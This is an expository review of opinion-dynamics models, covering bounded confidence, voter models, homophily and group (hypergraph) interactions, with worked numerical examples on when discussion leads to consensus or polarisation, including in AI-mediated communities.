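# Group interactions and homophily in opinion dynamics: when models predict that discussion polarises online and AI-mediated communities

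## Opinion models, groups and the meanings of polarisation

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people change their opinions as they influence one another, and how those changes shape opinion across a population. Researchers write down a rule for how one person reacts to others, apply it repeatedly to a simulated population, and look at where the opinions end up. Each simulated person is called an *agent*. An agent's opinion is usually either a number, such as one from 0 (entirely against a proposal) to 1 (entirely for it), or a label such as yes or no.

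For a long time, modellers struggled to produce lasting disagreement. Agents in the early models averaged the opinions of the people around them, and repeated averaging nearly always ends in agreement. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to produce the opposed camps that studies of real communities had found. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) took up his question almost forty years later. Models can produce these camps by assuming either that agents ignore people who are too different from them or that they cut ties with those people.

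### Compromise within a limit

Models of *bounded confidence* build on ignoring. Agents influence one another only if their disagreement is below a limit, the confidence bound.

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model two random agents meet at each step. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (2001), give the rule. If the two opinions x and x′ differ by less than the bound d, then

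x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′).

The number μ, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far each agent moves. If the opinions differ by more than d, nothing happens.

Two agents hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.5, which are 0.3 apart. If the bound is 0.4, they compromise. With μ at 0.5 both move to 0.35, and with μ at 0.2 they move to 0.26 and 0.44. If the bound is 0.2, their opinions stay the same however often they meet.

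A third agent at 0.35 is within reach of both agents, but it cannot bring them together if the bound stays at 0.2 and μ at 0.5. If it meets the agent at 0.2 first, both move to 0.275, which leaves the agent at 0.5 permanently out of reach, 0.225 away. If it meets the agent at 0.5 first, the agent at 0.2 is left permanently out of reach instead.

Something similar happens in large populations. Weisbuch and colleagues started from opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a chain of agents with intermediate opinions initially linked any two agents. These chains still broke when the bound was low. With bounds above about 0.3, all agents ended in one cluster near the average opinion. Below that, the number of clusters was roughly 1/(2d) rounded down, where d is the bound, which gives two clusters for a bound of 0.2 and five for 0.1. When 8 more tolerant agents, with a bound of 0.4, joined 192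 agents with a bound of 0.2, the population stayed in two clusters for a long while, then merged into one after about 60 meetings per agent.

The Hegselmann-Krause model also uses a bound, but all agents update at once. Each agent moves to the average of all opinions within the bound, including its own. (*The bridges to consensus* (2021) points out that if agents left out their own opinions, two agents within range of each other would swap opinions for ever.) With the three agents again at 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 and a bound of 0.2, the outer two move to 0.275 and 0.425 in the first round, and the middle one stays put. All three are now within range of one another, and in the next round they all arrive at 0.35. The agents and the bound are the same as before, but this time the agents agree because the middle one averaged both sides' opinions at once. This is not strictly a model of groups, since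 each agent averages over its own set of agents within the bound, but it hints that the format of a conversation could matter as much as the views of the people in it.

Hegselmann and Krause ran the model with 625 agents and random starting opinions. With a bound of 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. With 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and with 0.25 they agreed. The two camps begin to form when agents at the extremes, who have neighbours on one side only, drift inwards and opinions cluster a little way in from each end. These clusters then attract the more thinly spread opinions near them, and the middle empties. Hegselmann and Krause report that once the gap between two adjacent opinions exceeds the bound, the agents on either side never reconnect.

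Both rules are limited because agents only move towards other opinions, so no agent can become more extreme than the most extreme agent was at the start. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, the population's average opinion also stays constant, because when two agents interact they move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

### Copying a neighbour, or replacing one

The voter model is the standard starting point for opinions that are labels. At each step, a random agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour, meaning someone it is tied to in a social network. The model has no tolerance limit and no persuasion, yet a finite population always reaches consensus eventually through chance alone, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025). If 30% of agents begin with "yes" and everyone can meet everyone, the population has a 30% chance of becoming unanimous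 for "yes", and the average time to consensus grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Lasting division appears once agents can cut ties. In the adaptive voter model, the network and opinions evolve together. An agent who disagrees with a neighbour copies the neighbour's opinion with probability 1 − p, and with probability p replaces the tie with one to somebody who shares its own opinion. For two opinions, Starnini and colleagues give the critical value of p as (k − 2)/(k − 1), where k is the average number of ties per agent, so with four ties each it is two thirds. If p is higher than this, the network breaks into two unanimous communities with no contact between them. If p is lower, disagreeing agents stay in touch for a long time, and a finite population eventually agrees.

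Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, had earlier studied a version with very many opinions, each starting with about ten holders. Agents again had four ties on average. When fewer than about 46% of the steps moved a tie, one large like-minded community formed alongside some small ones, but above that threshold only small ones formed. Near the threshold, a slight change in how readily agents switch contacts can therefore determine whether a large community forms.

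This can apparently happen even if agents don't seek out similar people, as long as they drop the ones they disagree with. Basu and Sly (2015), in *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs*, studied two variants, one in which the new tie goes to someone with the same opinion and one in which it goes to anyone at random. They proved that if copying is rare enough compared with replacing ties, both variants very probably, and quickly, split into two disconnected communities with opposing opinions.

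### From pairs to groups

Much conversation takes place in groups, such as committees, group chats and comment threads. Mathematicians represent these groups with a *hypergraph*, a network whose links, called *hyperedges*, can each join any number of agents rather than only two. Each hyperedge stands for one discussion group, and an agent's *hyperdegree* is the number of groups it belongs to.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share a reading group, and Chloe, Dan and Eva share a neighbourhood chat. This community of five has two hyperedges, one for each group. Chloe's hyperdegree is two and everyone else's is one. An ordinary network of the same community has six links, three within each group, and would look the same if the links represented six private pairwise conversations.

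The lost information about who shares a group matters if people react to the group as a whole. Suppose Chloe changes her mind only when everyone else in a group disagrees with her. If Dan and Eva, the other members of her neighbourhood chat, disagree with her and her other two contacts agree, the chat can change her mind. If Ana and Dan disagree with her instead, neither group can, because she has an ally in each. The two cases look the same in the ordinary network because two of her four contacts disagree with her in both.

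A *group interaction*, also called a higher-order interaction, involves three or more agents at once, and its outcome depends on who is in the group. Battiston, Capraro and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-order interactions shape collective human behaviour*, argue that hypergraph models capture mechanisms of group formation and social contagion that pairwise models miss. Hickok, Kureh and colleagues (2021), in *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Hypergraphs*, extend bounded confidence to whole groups and stress that the group effects in their model cannot be reduced to a sum of pairwise effects.

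### Three things called homophily

Homophily is the tendency to associate with and listen to similar people. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) summarise it as "similarity breeds connection". The term covers at least three behaviours, which models often merge.

Whom a person meets depends only partly on preference. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) distinguishes choice homophily, a preference for similar people, from observed homophily, which also reflects who was available and the habit of befriending friends' friends. Someone in a town where nearly everybody votes the same way will have like-minded friends without having chosen them for their views. A recommender, an algorithm that selects the posts, people or groups a user sees, can produce the same result online by changing who is available.

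People also differ in whom they keep as friends, as in the adaptive voter model. *Analysis of Link Formation, Persistence and Dissolution in NetSense Data* (2016) distinguishes the formation of ties between people who agree from the faster decay of ties between people who don't. Both processes result in friends who are alike, so a researcher who overlooks them will attribute too much of the similarity to friends persuading each other.

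Homophily can also affect whom a person *heeds*, as it does in models with a confidence bound. *Selection and Influence in Cultural Dynamics* (Kempe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2013) models a population in which everybody interacts with everybody, but only sufficiently similar people can influence one another. Such a population can divide even when its contacts are perfectly mixed.

Showing users more posts from the other side changes whom they meet, so it should help where segregated contact is the problem but do nothing for people who meet the other side daily and ignore it. In the basic Deffuant-Weisbuch model, pairs meet at random, and similarity of opinion affects only whom agents heed. In the adaptive voter model with random new ties, it affects only which ties agents keep. If new ties go to like-minded agents instead, similarity affects both whom agents meet and which ties they keep,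 so a split cannot be attributed to either alone.

### What counts as polarisation

The terms for outcomes are even less consistent. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007), in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, warned that authors had used words like "polarization" with opposite meanings, and it is still worth checking which meaning an author intends.

*Consensus* is the state in which all, or nearly all, agents hold one opinion. That opinion can lie anywhere on the scale, and consensus at an extreme is called *radical consensus*. *Polarisation* is the division of a population into two opposed camps. *Fragmentation* is its division into separate opinion clusters, usually more than two, though some papers on voter-type models use the word for a split into two. Other papers depart further from these definitions. Holme and Newman use "consensus state" for a network of separate communities,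 each agreeing internally and possibly disagreeing with all the others. Hickok and colleagues use "polarisation" when separate communities settle on separate opinions, and add in a footnote that some researchers reserve the word for exactly two clusters.

One common measure of division is the normalised standard deviation, which is the spread of opinions around their average, rescaled so that 0 means perfect consensus and 1 means half the population sits at each end of the scale. Evenly spread opinions score about 0.58, which Starnini and colleagues suggest as a sensible line between populations closer to consensus and polarised ones. They concede that researchers have no agreed way to rank the cases in between.

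Psychologists use *group polarisation* to mean that discussion moves a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned. The term describes extremity and by itself implies nothing about whether the population is dividing. Two invented examples illustrate this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral.

| | Opinions before | Opinions after | Average distance from neutral | Normalised standard deviation |
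|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed group of five | −0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | from 0.4 to 0.7 | from 0.38 to 0.06 |
| Two like-minded groups of three | −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | from 0.3 to 0.7 | from 0.31 to 0.70 |

All three groups show group polarisation. The mixed group's average opinion moved from 0.2, slightly in favour, to 0.7. Its dissenter moved with the group, so this small population is far less divided than before and close to a radical consensus. The other population was grouped differently, and each of its groups became more extreme on its own side of neutral, which produced two camps that look hostile.

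The Deffuant-Weisbuch model cannot generate either row, because its agents never move beyond the most extreme opinions present at the start. *Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) proposes that exchanging arguments can push opinions outwards, because people who mostly talk to like-minded others keep hearing new reasons for what they already believe. In its model, this is enough to produce two opposed camps, even when no one tries to be different from people they dislike.

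### Communities that AI arranges or joins

An *AI-user community* is an online community of people who use AI systems, or one whose discussion an AI system arranges, facilitates or joins. A recommender typically does the arranging. Cau and colleagues note that language-model agents can already join online discussions and operate accounts on platforms such as X. In the models' terms, a recommender changes whom people meet, an AI participant adds a possibly persuasive member to a hyperedge, and a facilitator that summarises opposing views might change whom people listen to.

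We need to know which features of group exposure decide whether a community converges or divides, and whether anyone can observe them. The candidates include the size of groups, the number of groups each person belongs to, the mix of opinions within them and the ease of leaving. Another is *cross-cutting exposure*, the share of an agent's groups whose other members lean, on average, against the agent's own view. If Chloe belongs to one group with Ana and Ben, who agree with her, and another with Dan and Eva, who oppose her, her cross-cutting exposure is one half. These details matter because, as *Polarization on Social Media* observes of the twenty years of work that followed the Hegselmann-Krause model, small changes in the assumptions about individuals can lead to very different collective outcomes.

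Even a single conversation can be hard to interpret because, as Starnini and colleagues point out, different mechanisms can produce the same change in opinion. Suppose a person at −0.4 hears someone at 0.5 and moves to −0.2. This fits averaging, in which people move towards whatever they hear, but it fits argument exchange equally well, since an argument in favour should push anyone upwards. Suppose the same person then hears a milder ally at −0.1. Averaging predicts a move towards neutral, while both argument exchange and dislike of the ally predict a move away from it. Distinguishing all three mechanisms requires both conversations, with the person's opinion recorded before and after each, but social media data often give only indirect or biased information about opinions.

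## Compromise in groups with a limit on disagreement

A confidence bound is simple to apply to two people, because they have only one disagreement to measure. Three people have three, so anyone who extends the Deffuant-Weisbuch model to groups must decide how much disagreement is too much for the group as a whole. Some modellers measure how widely opinions are spread around the group's average, while others measure only the gap between the two most extreme members. This choice largely determines whether large groups bring a population to agreement or leave its opinions stuck apart.

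### Disagreement as spread

Hickok and colleagues measure the spread. Their model repeats three steps:

1. Pick one group at random, with every group in the hypergraph equally likely.
2. Calculate the group's *discordance*, which is the sample variance of its members' opinions.
3. If the discordance is below the bound c, move every member to the group's average opinion. If not, leave all opinions unchanged.

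For a group of n members with average opinion m, the discordance is

[(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / (n − 1).

Two people at 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5. Each is 0.5 away from it, so the squared distances add up to 0.5, and dividing by 1 gives a discordance of 0.5. This is above a bound of 0.3, so they cannot agree. If a third person joins them at 0.5, the squared distances still add up to 0.5, but the divisor is now 2. The discordance falls to 0.25, which is below the bound, so all three people move to 0.5.

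Hickok and colleagues call the third person a mediator. A mediator doesn't have to be exactly neutral, since any opinion between about 0.11 and 0.89 would work. For example, a mediator at 0.2 would bring the discordance down to 0.28, which is low enough for the group to settle at 0.4. This is a formal version of the hope that a moderate participant, perhaps an AI system, can bring opponents together.

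The bound of 0.3 is much looser here than in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model. The variance of two opinions is half the square of the gap between them, so a bound of 0.3 lets two people compromise across a gap of up to 0.77. On a scale from 0 to 1, a group of seven or more can't reach a variance of 0.3 however its members are divided, so every such group agrees. c has to be d²/2 to match a pairwise bound of d. A pairwise bound of 0.2 corresponds to c = 0.02, and one of 0.3 to c = 0.045.

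As in the pairwise model, the population's average opinion never changes, so any consensus lies at the average of the starting opinions. Group discussion therefore cannot bring a moderate population to a radical consensus.

Peixoto (2026), in *Higher orders need higher standards*, disputes a common argument for using hypergraphs in models like this one, that ordinary networks can represent only pairwise interactions. A network records an agent's neighbours, and a modeller can let the agent respond to all of them jointly, as Hegselmann and Krause did. On this view, hypergraphs are a special case of ordinary network models. That seems right about the notation, since one could write the variance rule on a network by adding a node for each group. Changing the notation would not change the predictions, which depend on the test for agreement and the sizes of the groups.

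### Disagreement as the widest gap

The alternative is the range rule, under which a group agrees only if the gap between its highest and lowest opinions is below the bound. If it is, everyone again moves to the group's average. *Group adaptation drives opinion dynamics in higher-order networks* (Agostinelli, Mancastroppa and Barrat, 2026) uses the range rule as its main rule and the variance rule as a check.

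Under the range rule, the mediator makes no difference, because the people at 0 and 1 are still just as far apart. Adding a member can widen a group's range or leave it unchanged, but can never narrow it. Adding moderates to deadlocked pairs should therefore tell the two rules apart, since some of those pairs would then agree under the variance rule but none would under the range rule.

Moderates can still help under the range rule, but only between meetings. Suppose the bound is 0.3 and three agents hold opinions of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45. A meeting of all three fails because their opinions span a range of 0.35. If the first two also belong to a smaller group that meets first, both move to 0.2. The full group's range is then 0.25, so its next meeting succeeds. In simulations by Agostinelli and colleagues, consensus required a higher bound when initial opinions were gathered around two peaks,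 which leaves fewer agents in the middle. The further apart the peaks were, the higher the bound had to be.

*Opinion Dynamics with Higher-order Bounded Confidence* (2022) extends the Hegselmann-Krause model by having each agent convene a discussion among its peers, and the result influences everyone present. Suppose an agent at 0.5 with a bound of 0.2 invites agents at 0.31 and 0.69. Both guests are within 0.2 of their host but 0.38 apart, so they would ignore each other one to one, yet the discussion their host convenes influences them both.

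How much the choice of rule matters depends on group size. Suppose opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and group members are chosen at random.

The expected sample variance is the same for every group size, because dividing by n − 1 rather than n makes it equal to the variance of the population the members come from. For opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, that variance is 1/3 (the average of x²) minus 1/4 (the square of the average of x), which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

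The expected range grows with group size. The opinions of n members cut the scale into n + 1 stretches, each with an expected length of 1/(n + 1). The range covers all of these except the two at the ends, so its expected length is (n − 1)/(n + 1).

The probability that a group's range is below a bound r is the sum of two cases. In the first, the lowest opinion is below 1 − r and the other n − 1 opinions are within r above it. Any of the n members could hold the lowest opinion, so this case has probability n(1 − r)rⁿ⁻¹. In the second, every opinion is above 1 − r, so the range must be below r. This case has probability rⁿ. The sum is nrⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)rⁿ, and the last column below gives its values for a bound of 0.3.

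| Members | Expected variance | Expected range | Chance that the range is below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.33 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.60 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.71 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.82 | 0.01% |

A variance bound of 0.045 makes the comparison fair because both rules then accept the same pairs, which pass 51% of the time. Groups of three pass 36% of the time under the variance rule and 22% under the range rule.

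Whether the variance rule favours large groups depends on the bound. As groups of randomly chosen members grow, their variance approaches 0.083, so nearly all large groups pass if the bound is above this value and nearly all fail if it is below. With the matched bound of 0.045, a large random group has almost no chance of passing under either rule.

### One dissenter among many

The two rules differ most when nearly everyone in a group agrees. Suppose n − 1 members share one opinion and a single dissenter is a distance D away. The range is D for any group size, but the variance is D²/n, which shrinks as the majority grows.

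When c = 0.02, which is equivalent to a pairwise bound of 0.2, one person can reach a compromise with a dissenter up to 0.2 away. This distance rises to 0.32 in a group of five, counting the dissenter, and to 0.45 in a group of ten. A group of more than 50 can reach a compromise with a dissenter at the opposite end of the scale.

Suppose twelve people with opinion 0.25 meet one person with opinion 0.75. The variance is 0.25/13, or 0.019, which is within the limit, so everyone moves to 0.29. The twelve shift by 0.04 and the dissenter by 0.46. Hickok and colleagues call a sudden move like the dissenter's *opinion jumping*, and they believe it is one of the main reasons their model reaches consensus much more easily than pairwise models.

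The paper defines a jump as a change larger than the bound c in a single step, and states that jumps require a group of at least three. That is true for the bound of 1 in its simulations but false for bounds below 0.5, because the definition compares a distance with a variance. With c at 0.02, two people 0.19 apart would each move by 0.095 and count as jumping. A better test is whether someone moves farther than anyone could in a pair. That limit is half the largest gap a pair can bridge, or 0.1 here, and the lone dissenter moved more than four times as far.

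A group with opinions at 0, 0.5 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, and so does a group with three members at 0 and one at 1. With a bound of 0.3, the first group meets in the middle, while in the second the member at 1 moves three quarters of the way to the others. Most people would call the first mediation and the second conformity, but under the variance rule they are equally easy. Hickok and colleagues suggest "peer pressure" as an interpretation of their rule. Evidence that moderates help a group to agree would therefore support only part of the rule, which also requires people far outside everyone else's range of tolerance to give way simply because the others agree among themselves.

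Whether a group can compromise also depends on how evenly it is split. If the twelve-to-one meeting instead had six people from each camp, the variance would rise from 0.019 to 0.068, well over the bound. Adding more people in equal numbers helps little, because the variance of an evenly split group never falls below a quarter of the squared gap, here 0.0625. So in this model a large, evenly balanced debate between two distant camps changes nobody's mind, but a large gathering of one camp converts a lone member of the other.

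Hickok and colleagues also define a version without the division by n − 1, so that discordance is the sum of squared distances. Adding members can never make agreement easier in this version. The group at 0, 0.5 and 1 has a discordance of 0.5, the same as the two opponents alone, and the thirteen-person meeting has 0.23 instead of 0.019. They suggest this version for situations where large groups find it harder to agree than small ones, but they don't work out its consequences. Much of what follows depends on dividing by n − 1.

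### Consensus without a threshold

*The critical value of the Deffuant model equals one half* proves that when neighbours on a network interact in pairs, they reach global consensus if the bound is above one half, while different opinions coexist if it is below. Hickok and colleagues cite simulations with about the same threshold when everyone can meet everyone. This threshold is higher than the 0.3 at which Weisbuch and colleagues saw a single cluster, probably because in a large population a few agents left at the extremes are enough to prevent complete agreement.

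Hickok and colleagues prove that their group model has no such threshold on a *complete hypergraph*, in which every possible set of two or more agents is a group. If opinions start within a limited interval of length L, consensus is certain, in the sense of having probability 1, once the number of agents exceeds

(L/√c + 1)(L²/c − 1).

For opinions between 0 and 1 and c = 0.02, this comes to about 395. A population of 396 therefore always agrees eventually. At the same level of tolerance, the population in Weisbuch and colleagues' model ended up in two camps.

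For the proof, suppose that the population has stopped changing but is still divided. Clusters too close together would have merged, so only a few can fit into the interval. With enough agents, one of these clusters must be large. Every possible group exists, including one made up of that whole cluster and a lone dissenter. If the cluster is large enough, this group's variance is below the bound, so the dissenter moves toward the cluster the next time the group meets. This contradicts the assumption that the population had stopped changing.

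Opinions may start in any pattern within the interval, including a lopsided one. The theorem does not cover how long agreement takes, which differs enormously depending on whether c is above or below the variance of the starting opinions.

If c is above this value, the agents agree quickly. Nearly every large group is within the limit on disagreement, and its members compromise on an opinion close to the population's average. A randomly drawn group includes about half of all agents, so among 1,000 agents only about one misses all of the first ten meetings.

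If c is below the variance of opinions, σ², nearly every group fails to compromise, and opinions change only when a group's members happen to be alike. For opinions that follow a bell curve, Hickok and colleagues prove that the expected time to the first successful meeting grows at least as fast as r[2/(1 + r)]ᴺ, where N is the number of agents and r = √(c/σ²) · exp[(1 − c/σ²)/2]. With a bound of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, r is about 0.97, and the expected time is at least two million draws for 1,000 agents and over five trillion for 2,000. In their simulations with 50,000 agents, convergence slows abruptly as the starting variance passes the bound.

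They warn that anyone who stops a simulation too early could mistake slow convergence for permanent division. An observer of a real community would have the same problem. In the example with 396 agents, the starting variance of 0.083 is more than four times the bound of 0.02, so consensus is certain in theory but too slow to expect in practice. *An opinion evolution model for online social networks considering higher-order interactions* reports that group interactions speed up full consensus in its simulations, and cites Hickok and colleagues as agreeing. Hickok and colleagues agree only for populations whose disagreement is already modest compared with their tolerance.

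### Half the population in one room

The complete hypergraph allows agents to meet in any combination, but this assumption is not neutral about group size, because most combinations are large. Picking one of these groups at random amounts to tossing a coin for each agent to decide whether it attends. With 1,000 agents, the average group has 500 members, and well over 99% of groups have between 450 and 550. The chance of drawing a group of ten or fewer is less than one in 10²⁷⁷. The theorem therefore describes a society in which each discussion involves a new random set of about half the population.

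Recorded groups are much smaller. Hickok and colleagues ran their model on emails from the energy company Enron, treating the sender and recipients of each message as a group. The largest group has 18 members, about an eighth of the 143 employees in the data. Agostinelli and colleagues used records from a conference where wearable sensors logged who was face to face with whom. The conference had 403 participants, and none of the 6,398 recorded groups had more than ten people, or 2.5% of participants.

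The Enron simulations are weak evidence that the prediction of consensus survives in small groups, even though all 2,000 runs ended in agreement. In half of the runs, opinions started between 0 and 1, and the bound was 1. No group's variance can exceed 0.5 on that scale, so the limit on disagreement never applied and agents averaged their opinions until they agreed. In the other 1,000 runs, initial opinions followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, so the bound could prevent some groups from compromising. It was still generous, because two people could compromise if their opinions were up to 1.4 standard deviations apart. For evenly spread opinions, that would equal a pairwise bound of about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at which Weisbuch and colleagues found a single cluster in a model without groups.

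Hickok and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations with 1,000 agents on what they call sparse hypergraphs, and these all reached consensus too. Their formula sets the number of groups of each size to the larger of 100 and the number of possible groups, which would make the hypergraph practically complete. They may have meant the smaller of the two, which gives 100 groups of almost every size. Either way, the average group has about 500 members, so we can't infer from these runs what happens in a population that talks in groups of five or ten.

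### Small groups that bridge communities

Another of their theorems gives part of the answer. They divide the population into communities and allow groups of any size within each one, but limit groups that bridge communities to M members. If the members of each community agree with one another, and any two communities that disagree are more than √(cM) apart, the division is permanent. The argument again uses the lone dissenter. The bridging group that can compromise most easily has M − 1 members from one community and one from the other, so if that group fails, all the others do too.

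In one example, 1,000 agents form two equal communities, one starting near 2 and the other near −2, with a bound of 1. The only groups that bridge the communities are pairs, and every possible cross-community pair exists. Each community agrees internally, but neither moves towards the other. The communities would need bridging groups of at least 17 agents to start moving closer. By contrast, if group size is unlimited and each possible bridging group has some fixed chance of existing, however small, the probability of a lasting split between internally united communities approaches zero as the population grows.

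So the number of contacts between communities can matter less than the size of the gatherings where they occur. However, the theorem only shows that an existing division will last, and the simulated communities held separate opinions from the start.

Moderately sized groups still help opposing camps compromise under the variance rule. Two camps at 0.25 and 0.75 can influence each other in pairs only if the pairwise bound is above 0.5. Groups of ten can begin to connect them at a variance bound equivalent to a pairwise bound of only 0.22, if some groups contain nine people from one camp and one from the other. People who sort themselves into like-minded groups may rarely form such groups, and a platform that balances its discussions will not form them.

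Chu and Porter (2022), in *A Density Description of a Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Hypergraphs*, model a population that grows without limit while group size stays fixed. They track the share of the population at each point on the opinion scale rather than individual agents. When a group reaches agreement, its members' share moves from their old opinions to the group's average. Over time, the whole population concentrates in narrow spikes, each a cluster of agents with the same opinion.

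Chu and Porter prove that these clusters end up separated by at least what they call the minimum isolation distance. This is the smallest gap at which a group with one member in one cluster and the rest in another fails the test. For groups of exactly three under the rule of Hickok and colleagues, the distance is √(3c).

They then calculate the outcome for groups of three, using several measures of spread and scaling each so that the minimum isolation distance is 1. Opinions start evenly spread between −D and D. For small D, one main cluster forms in the centre. As D increases, this cluster gains members until it abruptly splits into two equal clusters. When spread is measured as the average distance from the group's mean, the split occurs at a D between 1.8 and 1.9. The cluster also splits in simulations with up to 1,500 individual agents, though not at exactly the same value. At larger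 values of D, a small cluster reappears in the centre, grows and then splits too.

At the first split, the isolation distance is between 26% and 28% of the full range of opinions. This is close to the 30% bound below which Weisbuch and colleagues saw pairwise discussion produce more than one cluster. Groups of three therefore need about as much tolerance as pairs to avoid a split.

Chu and Porter's population is infinite, while Hickok and colleagues predict consensus in any sufficiently large population. The results are compatible because on a complete hypergraph the largest groups grow with the population. In groups of three, a majority facing a dissenter has at most two members, however many people hold its opinion elsewhere. A large majority can therefore win over distant dissenters only if enough of its members can be in the same group as them.

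### Large groups under the range rule

The range rule reverses the effect of large groups. Schawe and Hernández (2022) studied it in *Higher order interactions destroy phase transitions in Deffuant opinion dynamics model*. According to Agostinelli and colleagues, the agents in that paper belong to groups in a fixed hypergraph. If the range of a group's opinions is below the bound, all its members adopt the group's average opinion. Otherwise, they keep their own opinions.

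When people interact in pairs, raising the limit on disagreement moves the population abruptly from two camps to consensus. Schawe and Hernández found that this transition disappears once groups are large enough. Agostinelli and colleagues describe it as smoothed out, meaning that a divided population no longer unites suddenly at a particular level of tolerance.

The range rule may explain this, because larger groups are less likely to satisfy it. Consider an agent who belongs to ten groups in a population with evenly spread opinions and a bound of 0.3. If the groups are pairs, about five of them can agree at the start. If they have four members each, fewer than one can on average. With six members the average is 0.11, so most agents begin with no group in which they could change their minds. For half of all random groups to satisfy the rule, the bound has to be about 0.29 for pairs, 0.61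 for groups of four, 0.74 for groups of six and 0.84 for groups of ten.

One outlier prevents a whole group from compromising, even when the other members could have compromised among themselves. Because the groups are fixed, an agent whose groups all contain an outlier can't change its opinion until one of those outliers changes theirs in another group, and the outliers' other groups are probably blocked too. Real groups would often split up or lose the outlier, and Agostinelli and colleagues find that the abrupt transition returns when groups can do so.

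They also compare the two rules directly in groups that can split and merge. Under the range rule, consensus requires a bound of at least 0.3, and more when the initial groups are larger. Under the variance rule, the minimum bound is below 0.2 and does not rise with initial group size.

Most of that drop may reflect a change of units. Agostinelli and colleagues apply their variance bound to the standard deviation, which for two people is the gap divided by √2, so a range bound of 0.3 treats pairs the same way as a standard deviation bound of about 0.21. The effect of group size is harder to attribute to units. Larger groups make a population harder to unite if an extreme member can veto agreement, but not if moderates can offset extremes. Agostinelli and colleagues note that the range rule makes agreement hard for large groups, and cite a 1952 study of consensus in groups of different sizes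 as support for the rule in some contexts. But they, too, think it may be overly strict, because it ignores how many members a group has and how their opinions are distributed.

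## Copying the majority in fixed groups

Agents can compromise only if there are positions between their opinions. If the only options are yes and no, as in a vote on whether to ban someone from a forum, an agent can only keep its opinion or switch. Modellers must then decide how the agent's chance of switching depends on how many members of the group disagree with it.

Llabrés, Toral and colleagues (2026), in *Reducibility of higher-order to pairwise interactions*, study a family of such models with fixed membership, so agents change their opinions but never leave a group. Each step works as follows:

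1. Pick an agent at random, then pick one of its groups at random.
2. Find φ, the share of the group's other members who disagree with the agent.
3. Switch the agent's opinion with probability f(φ).

The simplest choice is *proportional copying*, f(φ) = φ, which means copying one random other member of the group. Another is the squared rule, f(φ) = φ². Suppose an agent has four others in its group. If one of them disagrees, φ is 1/4, and the agent switches with probability 0.25 under proportional copying and 0.0625 under the squared rule. If three disagree, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5625. Squaring therefore cuts the probability of switching by three quarters when one member disagrees, but by only a quarter when three do. As a result, the agent is nine times as likely to switch when facing three opponents as when facing one, compared with three times under proportional copying.

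The squared rule gives majorities an advantage. Suppose a large population forms a single group, and 75% of its agents hold the opinion yes. Under proportional copying, the next step turns a no into a yes with probability 0.25 × 0.75 and a yes into a no with probability 0.75 × 0.25. These are equal, so on average the split stays the same. Under the squared rule, the probabilities are 0.25 × 0.75², or about 0.14, and 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.047, so the majority gains an agent three times as often as it loses one.

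Llabrés and colleagues treat both rules as cases of f(φ) = φ^q, which favours the majority when q is above 1 and the minority when q is below 1. With q at 1/2, for example, a lone opponent among four changes the agent's opinion half the time, and the population drifts back towards an even split.

In a group of two, φ can only be 0 or 1, and squaring changes neither. The power therefore matters only in groups of three or more, where it also determines whether it matters how an agent's contacts are grouped. Take Chloe again, who shares a reading group with Ana and Ben and a neighbourhood chat with Dan and Eva. Two of her four contacts disagree with her. Her chance of switching in one update is:

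| Rule | Both opponents in the chat | One opponent in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared rule | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Switch only if all the others disagree | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone who knew Chloe's contacts but not her groups would predict her behaviour correctly under proportional copying, but not under the other two rules.

### Coexistence that only looks permanent

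Proportional copying in groups always ends in consensus, like the ordinary voter model, as long as the population is finite and connected, meaning that a chain of overlapping groups links any two agents. While both opinions survive, at least one group must contain both, because otherwise a chain of unanimous groups would carry a single opinion to everybody. In that mixed group, an agent who holds no has some chance of switching to yes. This remains true after each switch until everyone holds yes, so the whole population can reach yes in at most one switch per agent. Such a run of switches may be very unlikely, but its probability never falls below some fixed positive number, so with unlimited time the population eventually reaches one consensus or the other.

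The argument holds for every power q because it requires only that any opposition has some chance of success. "Polarisation" in these models can therefore only mean that both opinions coexist for a long time.

Consensus can take a very long time. For proportional copying from an even split, Llabrés and colleagues estimate that it takes about N ln 2 × (μ − 1)/(μ − 2) updates per agent, where N is the number of agents and μ is the number of contacts each one has. In a community of a million people who each have ten contacts and reconsider once a day, that is more than 2,000 years. People continue to disagree during that time, but the opinions are hardly segregated. In a very large population, the same approximation puts 44% of ties between people who disagree, compared with 50% if opinions were scattered at random.

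### Rules that freeze a division

A division can become permanent if weak opposition never makes an agent switch. Under a threshold rule, f is 0 when φ is below some level T and 1 otherwise. The strictest version sets T at 1, so an agent switches only when everyone else in the group disagrees with it. A group of four split two against two then never changes, because each member has one other who agrees with it. If every mixed group contains at least two agents on each side, nobody in the population can ever switch.

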